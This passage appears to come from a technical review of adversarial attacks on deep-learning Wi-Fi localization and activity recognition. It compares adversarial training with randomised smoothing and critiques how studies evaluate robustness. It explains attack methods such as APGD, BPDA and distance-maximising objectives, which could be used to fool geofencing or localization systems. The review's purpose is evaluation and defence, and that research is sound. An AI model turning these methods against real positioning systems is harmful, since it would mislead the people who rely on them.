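*Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial training with randomised smoothing. A smoothed network is trained with noisy inputs. It classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and gives the most common answer.

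Without a defence, their white-box attacks succeeded up to 97.0% of the time and their black-box attacks up to 95.6%. The table gives the lowest success rates they report with each defence. The black-box attack on the smoothed network used a single perturbation for all inputs.

| Test attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6% | 7% |
| PGD | 15.9% | 29.1% |
| DeepFool | 45.6% | 13.8% |
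| Black-box | about 2% | below 2% |

These are best cases, so typical results were presumably worse. The paper's introduction also doesn't state which attack was used in training for each figure, so readers can't tell from the table how well training on one method protects against another. Yin and colleagues warn that adversarial training may fail against attack methods it did not include.

DeepFool was the most successful attack on the adversarially trained network but not on the smoothed one. This is probably because its perturbations end just past the decision boundary, so the random noise in smoothing moves many of the copies back across it, and the correct answer can win the vote. As with AdvLoc, DeepFool's success rate is hard to interpret without the size of its perturbations.

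Smoothing also offers a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. For a given input, one can calculate a radius within which no perturbation changes the smoothed network's answer, except for a small chance of error from the random sampling. The radius is measured in the L2 norm at the network's input, so the guarantee depends only on the size of the change there, whether the attacker added numbers or multiplied the channel.

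Yin and colleagues certified 70.1% of their test samples in this way, for perturbations with up to 0.00005 times the signal's power. FooLoc's perturbations, at −18 decibels, have about 0.016 times the signal's power, which is more than 300 times that limit.

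## Wi-Fi activity recognition: attacks larger than those used in training

An attacker can use larger perturbations than those a network was trained against. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested this with channel state information (CSI) in a benchmark published in November 2025 and later revised. They trained networks against small perturbations, then attacked them with perturbations about three times as large. On average, the activity-recognition networks lost most of their accuracy.

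The benchmark covers activity recognition and the identification of people, not localization. Both tasks depend on how a person's body disturbs the Wi-Fi signals between other devices. The findings are still relevant to localization because AdvLoc and similar systems also feed CSI to a classifier, and the attacks follow the gradient in the same way. AdvLoc's classifier also uses the same ResNet-18 design.

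However, activity recognition differs from localization in two important ways. A fingerprint depends mostly on what stays the same, while an activity appears as a change over time, so these networks read 250 consecutive measurements. Activity labels also have no distances between them, so the benchmark's percentages can't be converted into position errors.

### An attack that adjusts its own step size

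PGD works badly if the attacker chooses an unsuitable step size, and a developer may then think a network is more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD (APGD) to avoid this problem. The attacker chooses only the number of steps, and the algorithm does the rest:

1. It starts with a step size η of 2ε, which is long enough to cross the whole set of allowed perturbations.
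2. It takes a step along the gradient direction g and projects the result back into the allowed set, then mixes in some of the previous movement:

 z = Π(xₜ + η · g)

 xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

3. It remembers the altered input with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, it halves η if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves η if neither the step size nor the highest loss has changed since then. After halving, it continues from the best input it has found.

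With 200 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 44, 82, 114, 140, 160, 174, 186 and 198. The long first stage explores the allowed set, and the later stages refine the best result.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. The average gain was small: the PGD version that was most often best reduced accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. APGD is mainly useful because it doesn't depend on a lucky choice of step size.

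The choice of loss can also weaken an attack. Suppose a network gives three classes the raw scores 10, 4 and 1. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted class, but it brings the probability of that class so close to one that a computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a photograph classifier for which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

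They proposed another loss, the difference of logits ratio:

−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores above, the loss is −6/9, or −0.67, with or without the factor of 100.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used cross-entropy for activity recognition and a targeted version of the ratio loss for identification. They did not use all of AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as combining APGD under both losses with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack.

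### Trained at 20 decibels, tested at 10

The benchmark has four datasets, with one for each task from each of two collections. NTU-Fi was recorded in a controlled laboratory and contains six activities and 14 people. CSI-Bench was recorded with consumer devices in homes and offices, and the parts used here contain five activities and five people.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained five architectures on each dataset:

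- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made of fully connected layers;
- LeNet, a small convolutional network;
- ResNet-18;
- a BiLSTM, which processes the measurements in time order and in reverse;
- TimeSformer, which applies attention across time and across the other dimensions.

They state the perturbation budget as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, where the "noise" is the perturbation. A higher number therefore means a weaker attack. The largest allowed L2 norm is

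ε = 10^(−SNR/20) · ‖x‖₂

At 20 decibels, the norm of the perturbation can be up to 0.1 times that of the signal, and at 10 decibels up to 0.316 times. The 10-decibel limit is about 3.2 times as large in norm, or ten times as large in power.

For adversarial training, they trained networks already trained on clean data for another 20 epochs with the min-max objective. They used APGD at 20 decibels, with 100 steps and three restarts, for training, and APGD at 10 decibels, with 200 steps and ten restarts, for testing. They ran the same test on networks defended by randomised smoothing.

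The table shows average accuracy for activity recognition, with standard deviations after the ± signs. The guessing rates assume that all activities are equally common.

| | NTU-Fi | CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 20% |
| Adversarial training, clean | 95.2% | 84.4% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 36.3 ± 41.0% | 9.0 ± 12.6% |
| Randomised smoothing, under attack | 28.6% | 22.5% |

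Adversarial training seems to have reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Before this training, the five networks averaged an F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) of 97.0% on NTU-Fi and 87.0% on CSI-Bench. Under attack, however, the CSI-Bench networks did worse than guessing.

A simple linear score illustrates the failure. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1.0 and the worst perturbation at 20 decibels reduces that lead by 0.5. The network still answers correctly under every attack of that strength. At 10 decibels, the worst perturbation reduces the lead by 1.58, and the answer is wrong. Training at 20 decibels does not require a lead large enough to withstand the 10-decibel attack.

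The test attack also had more steps and restarts than the training attack, but its larger budget is probably the main difference. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested adversarially trained networks under PGD at 20 decibels, and the larger networks kept an F1 score of 84.2% for activities on NTU-Fi. The networks and the attack differed slightly, but the gap between 84.2% and 36.3% is much larger than the differences Croce and Hein usually found between PGD and APGD.

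Some of the errors at 10 decibels may be unavoidable, because an attacker can shift two sufficiently similar recordings to their midpoint, making them identical. For two recordings of equal norm, whether this is possible depends on their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same shape and 0 if they have nothing in common. The attacker can merge recordings with a similarity of at least 0.98 at 20 decibels, and at least 0.8 at 10 decibels. Fingerprints from neighbouring training spots could easily be that similar, and then no form of training would let a localization network tell them apart under this attack. The resulting error could still be small, since the spots are close together.

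Xiao and colleagues' FooLoc, a radio attack, uses perturbations with about 0.126 times the signal's norm. If this ratio is comparable to the 20-decibel ratio used in training, the attack's perturbations would be slightly larger than those in training.

They may not be comparable, because Gopalakrishnan and Hailes standardise the amplitudes on each subcarrier by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. For a subcarrier whose amplitude averages 40 with a standard deviation of 4, a change of 0.316 standard deviations is about 1.3 units, or 3% of the average amplitude. If the budget applies after standardisation, a 10-decibel attack on the network's input could correspond to a change about 30 decibels below the original signal.

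### Five networks with very different results

On NTU-Fi, the standard deviation of 41.0 points is larger than the average accuracy of 36.3%. If these figures summarise one result for each of the five networks, almost none of them was close to the average. At least one network must then have kept an accuracy of 73% or more, so the other four averaged no more than about 27%.

On CSI-Bench, by contrast, the same kind of calculation shows that no network can have kept more than about 34%, so all of them failed badly.

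One likely reason for the large spread on NTU-Fi is that each network's accuracy drops sharply at a different attack budget. All the networks stay accurate under a weak attack and all fail under a very strong one, but at budgets in between, only some fail. The earlier version's results fit this, since at 20 decibels the larger networks' F1 scores on NTU-Fi activities had a standard deviation of only 3.2 points. Undefended networks followed a similar pattern on NTU-Fi activities, where attacks succeeded 3.0 ± 3.0% of the time at 40 decibels and 64.8 ± 36.2% at 5 decibels.

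The most robust NTU-Fi network may also be less robust than it appears. The attack on activity recognition used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident, so the attack can fail even if the network is vulnerable. Repeating the attack with the ratio loss would test whether this happened.

Among undefended networks, the MLP resisted attacks best on average, while ResNet-18 and TimeSformer were the most vulnerable for activity recognition. This doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' conclusion, based on AdvLoc and one shallower network, that depth and complexity make a network robust. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that simple architectures are more resilient than high-capacity ones. But their MLP has up to 96 million parameters, far more than ResNet-18's 11.2 million, so it is simple in structure but not small. In the earlier version, which used a partly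 different set of networks, they found larger networks more robust than tiny ones. On this evidence, a developer can't predict robustness from size or depth and would have to test each network.

### Why identification looked almost perfectly robust

After adversarial training, the identification networks kept 99.9% accuracy under attack on NTU-Fi and 98.5% on CSI-Bench. These results don't show that adversarial training works better for identification than for activity recognition, because the identification attacks had to make the network choose a particular wrong person, while the activity attacks only had to cause any wrong answer, which is easier.

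Adversarial training also had little to improve on CSI-Bench, where attacks without physical constraints succeeded against undefended identification networks only 2.2% of the time on average.

In the earlier version, targeted PGD attacks against undefended identification networks on NTU-Fi succeeded 33.8% of the time, and untargeted attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time. The attacker's goal may not account for the whole difference, because the untargeted figure also includes DeepFool.

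In the revised version's tests of undefended networks, the attack tried up to five target people for each recording and counted as successful if it worked for any of them. The CSI-Bench data include only five people, so this covers every wrong answer and makes the attack almost as flexible as an untargeted one. If the test of the defences worked the same way, the result on CSI-Bench needs another explanation. Four of the five networks identified the people in CSI-Bench perfectly on clean data, so the recordings of different people may be very far apart. The data come from five environments, and if each person appears mostly in one of them, the network might only need to recognise the environment.

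For localization, the untargeted results are more relevant to an attacker who only wants to hide. An attacker who wants to get past a geofence needs a targeted attack, but several target positions may work, and some may be very close to the true one.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing reached 22.5% accuracy on CSI-Bench activities, compared with 9.0% for adversarial training, but this was still close to random guessing. On NTU-Fi it was slightly worse on average, by 7.7 points, but the adversarially trained networks varied so much that this difference means little.

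Smoothing's guarantee comes from a theorem. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, consider a network f that receives the input x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every value. Let p_A be the probability that f gives its most common answer, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier always answers A, and they proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

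R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change that answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The proof works because a perturbation only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy inputs. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most noisy inputs from one could equally have come from the other. With two classes, the worst possible f has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. The probability of A then falls to

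Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a shift of 0.4 reduces the probability of A to 0.68, so A still wins the vote. At 0.64, the probability reaches one half and the guarantee ends.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the operator estimates it from many noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound with a small, preset chance of error. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also set any negative values to zero after adding noise. The guarantee still holds because the theorem assumes nothing about f, so this operation can count as the first step of f.

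Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed network classifies correctly and for which R is at least a chosen radius. Apart from the small chance of error, it can't be higher than the accuracy under any attack within that radius. But certified accuracy at a small radius can be much higher than accuracy under a larger attack, because the certificate doesn't cover perturbations beyond its radius. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 37% at a radius of 1 and 19% at a radius of 2.

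With CSI, the certified radius can be far smaller than the attack. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained their smoothed networks at 20 decibels too. Suppose this means the noise's total norm is 0.1 times the signal's. An NTU-Fi recording has 3 × 114 × 250 = 85,500 values, so σ is 0.1/√85,500, or about 0.00034, times the signal's norm. If f gives the right answer for 99% of the noisy copies, R is about 0.0008 times the signal's norm. The 10-decibel attack is roughly 400 times as large as R. For CSI-Bench, which has 14,000 values per recording, it is about 160 times as large.

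More noise would increase R, but it would also hide the signal. Certifying a perturbation of 0.1 times the signal's norm on NTU-Fi with the same 99% agreement would require noise with more than 12 times the signal's norm, and few networks could recognise anything through that much noise.

The perturbation limit in Yin and colleagues' certificates corresponds to 43 decibels, while a 10-decibel attack has 2,000 times as much power. Smoothing is a good way to rule out tiny perturbations of any shape, but these certificates do not cover attacks at 10 or even 20 decibels.

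### Perturbations that look like radio signals

In all of the defence results above, the attacker can change each input value independently. In real radio channels these values are correlated, because neighbouring subcarriers usually fade together, the channel changes gradually as people move, and nearby antennas receive related signals.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes therefore repeated their attacks on undefended networks with added constraints. After each step, the program does the following:

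1. It spreads the perturbation across neighbouring subcarriers.
2. It smooths the perturbation over time.
3. It mixes the perturbation across antennas to match the correlations in the clean signal.
4. It scales the result down if it exceeds the budget.

A penalty in the attack's objective also keeps the altered recordings statistically similar to clean ones.

| Undefended networks, attack success | Without constraints | With constraints |
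|---|---|---|
| Activities, NTU-Fi | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Activities, CSI-Bench | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Identification, CSI-Bench | 2.2% | 5.4% |

The constraints halve the success of activity attacks on NTU-Fi and reduce it by about three quarters on CSI-Bench. If a perturbation raises one subcarrier and lowers the next, the two changes largely cancel in the first step, so an attack that depends on such fine detail loses most of its effect. The increase for identification is small compared with the variation between tests, which had a standard deviation of 11.7 points with constraints.

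Constraints also weakened attacks made without knowledge of the individual recording. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes computed a universal perturbation to add to every input. At 10 decibels, it succeeded 72.3% of the time on CSI-Bench activities without constraints and 20.5% with them. On NTU-Fi, the figures were 59.1% and 30.3%. An attacker who can't measure the victim's CSI in time could still cause an undefended network to make many errors.

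Part of the reduction may come from a poorer search. The program smooths the whole perturbation at every step, so it repeatedly blurs the contributions of early steps. An attacker who searched directly among smooth perturbations and calculated how each one affects the loss might find more harmful ones that satisfy the same constraints.

The size of the effect also differs between versions of the benchmark. In the earlier version, constrained PGD attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, even at 10 decibels, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes said the constraints almost neutralised the attack. The revised version used APGD and partly different networks and data, and constrained attacks on activity recognition succeeded about 20 to 25% of the time.

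The benchmark paper acknowledges that the constraints are only a mathematical proxy for real transmission. A receiver adjusts its amplification and synchronises itself to each packet. Neither step has usable gradients, so an attacker can't calculate the worst transmitted signal by ordinary optimisation. The benchmark instead applies every perturbation digitally, after the receiver has measured the CSI.

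Gopalakrishnan and Hailes consider their additive attacks to include the multiplicative ones a radio can produce, since multiplying x by a factor α equals adding (α − 1)x. But this holds only if the added part fits within the budget. Tripling the signal adds twice its norm, more than six times what a 10-decibel budget allows. Li and colleagues transmitted attacks on activity recognition with factors of up to 3, and most of them succeeded. A low attack success rate under the benchmark's constraints therefore doesn't guarantee that a network would withstand an actual transmitter.

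## What an adaptive test requires, and which studies met it

A network can survive a test because no perturbation within the budget is harmful or because the attack failed to find one, and the accuracy figure is the same in both cases. An adaptive attack is meant to rule out a failed search by using knowledge of how the defence works to get around it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the adaptive evaluation the most important section of any paper that proposes a defence, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

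Their rule about what the attacker knows is Kerckhoffs' principle, which comes from cryptography. The designer assumes that the attacker knows everything about the system except a small secret, such as a key. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and queries to the system must not reveal it. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing actual and expected outputs.

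Random testing can't replace a deliberate search for failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

### When the gradient misleads the attacker

FGSM, PGD and MIM all need a gradient that points towards harmful perturbations. Gradient masking makes the gradient useless for finding these perturbations, but they still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking. Using new attacks, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits set in each defence's paper.

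The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. On CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy against attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.031, and a network from cascade adversarial training kept 15% with about half that budget. Adversarial training therefore has a better record than most of its rivals, at least when developers train with a strong iterative attack rather than a one-step attack, which can itself cause gradient masking.

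Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of masking and a way around each:

- **The defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding.** The attacker runs the system normally to get its output but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. This method is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
- **The defence is random, so each gradient calculation gives a different answer.** The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation.
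- **The defence is a very long chain of calculations, so the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.** The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables that avoid the long chain.

Suppose a localization system rounds two scaled signal strengths to the nearest tenth, then applies the weights (2, −1). A fingerprint of (0.38, 0.22) becomes (0.4, 0.2) and scores 0.6, so the system correctly answers spot A. Rounding removes any tiny change to either reading, so the gradient is zero and FGSM changes nothing. BPDA computes the gradient as if rounding left the readings unchanged, which gives (2, −1). With ε = 0.3, the attacker changes the fingerprint to (0.08, 0.52). The system rounds this to (0.1, 0.5) and the score falls to −0.3, so rounding stopped FGSM but did not make the system robust.

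Some localization defences use a program to clean a fingerprint before it reaches the network. The program usually returns something close to its input, so an attacker using BPDA can compute gradients as if it changed nothing. If the program is a smooth neural network, the attacker can often compute the gradient through it directly. AdvILoc adds random noise inside the network, so an attacker should average over that noise.

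### Five checks on the attack

Athalye and colleagues also list signs of masking that a reader can look for in published results. Stated as checks, they are:

1. An iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack.
2. A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box attack.
3. An attack with no budget limit should always succeed.
4. Random sampling within the budget should not find harmful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
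5. A larger budget should never help the defender.

They warn that the list may not cover every case of masking, so passing all five checks doesn't prove that a network is robust.

For localization, the third check needs a definition of success in metres. On the 55-metre path in Gufran and colleagues' *SENTINEL* study, an attacker with no limit on perturbation size can make each device appear at the end farther from it. If the network is accurate and devices are spread evenly along the path, this gives an average error of about 41 metres. An unlimited attack that causes much less error has not found the worst perturbation.

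AdvLoc may fail this check. Wang and colleagues don't state the scale of their inputs. If the values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 1 can replace the entire input, and accuracy should fall to zero. But in the corridor, the undefended network's accuracy stayed above 0.6 under all three attacks. At the corridor's training spots, FGSM also added the most error at ε = 0.6 and slightly less at ε = 1. This isn't necessarily masking, because one long FGSM step can easily overshoot the most harmful point. Either way, the curves understate what an attacker with those budgets could do.

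Patil and colleagues found that the effect of their attacks hardly depended on the budget ε. Their undefended floor classifier was already close to random guessing at small budgets, so larger ones could do little more, and the weak dependence on ε need not be another warning sign.

The clearest failure is in Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's benchmark of Wi-Fi activity recognition. Their MLP appeared the most robust of the five undefended networks. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded against the MLP on the NTU-Fi activity data, averaged over tests with and without physical constraints.

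| Attack on the MLP | Budgets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, computed for each recording | Average of 5, 10, 20 and 40 dB | 4.2 ± 2.6% |
| Transferred from other architectures | Average of 5, 10, 20 and 40 dB | 7.5 ± 9.6% |
| One universal perturbation for all recordings | 10 dB | 34.3 ± 12.6% |

A white-box attacker could use the universal perturbation, so the white-box attack should do at least as well at 10 decibels. If the standard deviation of its success rate covers the eight combinations of budget and constraints, that rate can't have exceeded about 11% in any of them. The size limits on the two perturbations differ slightly, because Gopalakrishnan and Hailes set the universal perturbation's limit from the average recording and the white-box perturbation's limit from each recording. This difference probably doesn't explain a threefold gap. More likely, the white-box search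 failed, perhaps because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanished. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's conclusion that simple architectures are more resilient relies partly on the results for this network.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack automates some of this checking. It runs APGD with two different losses, a search for the smallest harmful perturbation, and a random search that needs no gradient. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so a network that merely hides its gradients is less likely to pass.

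AutoAttack is still a fixed set of attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that existing attacks with default settings may work badly against a new defence, however strong they were against older ones. AutoAttack also searches for inputs that a model mislabels, so it doesn't apply directly to a network that outputs coordinates. On a classifier such as AdvLoc's, it could count shifting the prediction to a neighbouring spot as a complete success.

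### Ten steps of a tenth of the budget

Wang et al., Patil et al. and Boora et al. give almost the same formula for PGD. The attack starts at the clean input and takes N steps, each of length α in the direction of the gradient. All three suggest α = ε/N but don't give N in their descriptions of the attack.

With N = 10, each step covers a tenth of the budget, so the ten steps reach its edge only if they all point in exactly the same direction. The table shows how far other paths get.

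| Path | Final distance from the clean input |
|---|---|
| Ten steps in a straight line | ε |
| A turn of 10 degrees after every step | 0.88ε |
| Five steps, then five at right angles to them | 0.71ε |
| Eight steps forward and two back | 0.6ε |

A neural network's gradient usually changes direction during the attack, so the perturbation stops short of the edge of the allowed region. Using the gradient's signs causes a similar problem. If a reading's gradient changes sign after seven of the ten steps, that reading ends only 0.4ε from its clean value.

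Raising N doesn't solve this if the step shrinks in proportion, because a thousand steps of ε/1000 still add up to ε. The attacker needs a longer total path. Forty steps of ε/10 add up to 4ε, so the attack can reach the edge early and use its remaining steps to search along it for a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues' 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 allowed a path a third longer than the budget.

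Starting at the clean input also limits the attack, because it normally follows the same path every time and repeating it finds nothing new. If that path leads to a low peak in the loss, the attack misses any higher ones. With random starts, each run can explore a different part of the allowed set. If one run in five finds a harmful perturbation, ten independent runs find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A random start also needs a longer path, because it may begin near one edge of the allowed set while the worst perturbation is at the opposite edge, up to 2ε away.

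The short attack misled the undefended networks in all three studies. Its weakness matters more for a defended network, because a failed attack then counts as evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks until the search converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested their defences with 200 steps and ten restarts, or about 2,000 gradient calculations per recording.

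Wang and colleagues generated their perturbations with CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, and the settings they used may have differed from the printed formula. Publishing the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts would show whether they did.

### Attacking the distance

A stronger search still has to look for the right thing. For AdvLoc, the harm is the distance between the estimate T = Σ tᵢpᵢ and the true position T*. An adaptive attacker would therefore maximise

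‖Σ tᵢ pᵢ(x + η) − T*‖²

The gradient with respect to the network's raw scores zᵢ shows how this differs from cross-entropy. With y as the correct spot, the two gradients are:

- cross-entropy: pᵢ for every wrong spot, and p_y − 1 for the correct one;
- squared distance: 2pᵢ (tᵢ − T) · (T − T*).

Cross-entropy does not depend on where the wrong spots are. The distance objective gives more weight to spots further from the current estimate in the direction of the error.

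For example, a device stands at the first of four spots in a corridor, and the network gives the spots probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. The estimate is 0.77 metres. The table shows how each objective divides its upward push among the three wrong spots.

| Wrong spot | Cross-entropy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 67% | 38% |
| 3.6 m | 23% | 37% |
| 5.4 m | 10% | 26% |

Cross-entropy mostly promotes the neighbouring spot, which would add little error. The distance objective gives the farthest spot a share two and a half times as large as cross-entropy does.

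The distance objective can also leave the attack without a usable gradient. If the clean estimate is exactly right, T − T* is zero and so is the gradient, so the attack never starts. An attacker can avoid this with a random start, or by choosing a false position and minimising the estimate's distance from it. If the network is very confident, the probabilities of distant spots are so close to zero that their gradients vanish. The attacker can then raise a distant spot's raw score directly, much as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. A thorough test would try several objectives and several false positions for each device, and report the largest error.

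Carlini and colleagues also describe measuring the average size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds, which requires no fixed budget. For geofencing, this could be the smallest perturbation that moves a device's estimated position from outside the boundary to inside it. This would be easier to interpret than an average error because it measures the attack that the operator wants to prevent.

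The attacker also has to take the gradient through every calculation between the point of attack and the final position. Huang and colleagues' white-box attack does this from the transmitted sequence through to the weighted average. The attack measures distance from the network's estimate for the clean signal, so the attacker doesn't need to know the phone's true position.

The objective and its gradient are both zero when the phone sends an undistorted signal, so the search has to start from some other sequence. The paper doesn't specify that sequence or say whether more than one was tried.

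AdvLoc's attack begins much later, at the finished tensor. It can change the angles and amplitudes independently, although a real receiver calculates both from the same signals. Malware could do this, but an attacker who can change only the radio signal would also need the gradient through the angle calculation. If a step in the receiver has no usable gradient, the attacker could use a smooth approximation, as in BPDA, or measure how the output responds to small changes in the signal.

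### How the studies compare

The table covers studies that trained a network to resist attacks. It omits Patil et al. and Xiao et al., who attacked only undefended localization networks. A "yes" in the fifth column means the researchers calculated new perturbations using the defended network.

| Study and task | Training attack | Test attack | What differed | Recomputed on the defended network? | Adaptive? |
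|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Wi-Fi localization | FGSM, PGD or MIM | Same method as in training | Training budget not stated; otherwise nothing | Not stated | No |
| Boora and colleagues, cellular localization | FGSM, PGD and MIM | Same three methods | Training budget not stated; otherwise nothing | Not stated | No |
| Gufran and colleagues, Wi-Fi localization, simulated | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, PGD and MIM, ε = 0.1 to 0.5 | Method and budget; norm unclear | Apparently | No |
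| Gufran and colleagues, Wi-Fi localization, real devices | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Up to five rogue access points | Method, budget and route | No, attack used no network | No |
| Goswami and colleagues, Wi-Fi localization | Random distortions | Random distortions | At most the strength | No, attack used no network | No |
| Huang and colleagues, Wi-Fi and cellular localization | Random sequences | Sequences from a gradient search | Method | Yes | Mostly |
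| Cao and colleagues, Wi-Fi sensing | WiIntruder perturbations, labeled as attacks | WiIntruder perturbations | Nothing | No | No |
| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, activity recognition | APGD, 20 dB | APGD, 10 dB | Budget, steps and restarts | Not stated, but likely | Partly |

An adaptive attack on an adversarially trained network can be simple, but the attacker has to recompute the perturbations on the defended weights, search thoroughly and maximise the right quantity. Wang and colleagues generated perturbations for each new tensor, but neither they nor Boora and colleagues specify whether they used the original weights or the defended ones.

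Huang and colleagues came closest to an adaptive test of a localization defence. They attacked the defended network itself and tried to increase the distance error, so their evidence for some protection is more convincing than AdvLoc's, although their search may have missed worse sequences. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes ran the most thorough search, but their attack was on activity recognition and used only the cross-entropy loss. It still broke most of the defended networks, which is reliable evidence that those defences fail, even if the attack could have been stronger.

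A study can meet several basic requirements without inventing a new attack. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through Carlini and colleagues' checklist, which includes testing with attacks not used in training, not relying on FGSM, plotting success against budget, and trying a gradient-free attack. AdvLoc's tests of its defended networks plotted results against the budget, but they used only the attack each network was trained on.

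*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends reporting both false and true positives for defences that detect attacks, as Cao and colleagues' does. It also found that most detectors that catch simple attacks such as FGSM fail against stronger ones.

### Is a white-box attacker realistic?

A developer might reply that real attackers rarely have a copy of the network. Wang and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to obtain a private localization model, and Huang and colleagues say the knowledge their white-box attack needs is difficult to acquire. The benchmark by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes offers some support for this reply. The table shows average attack success against undefended activity-recognition networks.

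| Data and budget | White-box | Transferred from another network |
|---|---|---|
| NTU-Fi, 20 dB | 34.5% | 2.1% |
| NTU-Fi, 10 dB | 58.9% | 7.7% |
| CSI-Bench, 20 dB | 47.7% | 3.6% |
| CSI-Bench, 10 dB | 59.2% | 13.0% |

Hiding the network appears to help a lot. The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the transfer attacks ran for 30 steps and the white-box attacks for 100. The averages also include poor choices of substitute network, and a careful attacker would look for a better one. On the other hand, each substitute was trained on the same dataset as its target, which a real attacker might not have.

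Results for localization are less reassuring. In Huang and colleagues' indoor experiment, random sequences did nearly as much damage as the white-box attack. At the new laboratory spots in AdvLoc, FGSM examples crafted on a substitute model did about three quarters as much damage as a white-box attack.

A network's weights are also a poor secret by Carlini and colleagues' standard. Every user has a copy if the network runs on phones, and an attacker can query a network on a server to train a substitute, as Wang and colleagues did. Retraining from a new random start changes the weights but may not remove the weakness, since many of Kurakin and colleagues' adversarial photographs fooled two separately trained copies of a network.

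White-box testing is still the standard. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes take the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks from NIST AI 100-2 E2025, a 2025 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They say the white-box setting is the most commonly studied because it allows worst-case evaluation. They also argue that digital attacks without physical constraints overstate the danger from real transmitters, and they describe their own digital tests as an upper bound on the damage. But the damage found by a search for attacks is only a minimum for what is possible, because a better search may find more.

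Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may target a weaker attacker if its developer states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A developer could reasonably claim protection only against someone with one antenna and no access to the network. Even then, the test should assume the attacker knows which defence the developer used. A fair black-box test of AdvLoc would therefore train the substitute adversarially too, try several substitutes, and run the perturbations they produce against the defended network. Wang and colleagues don't report the result of such a test.
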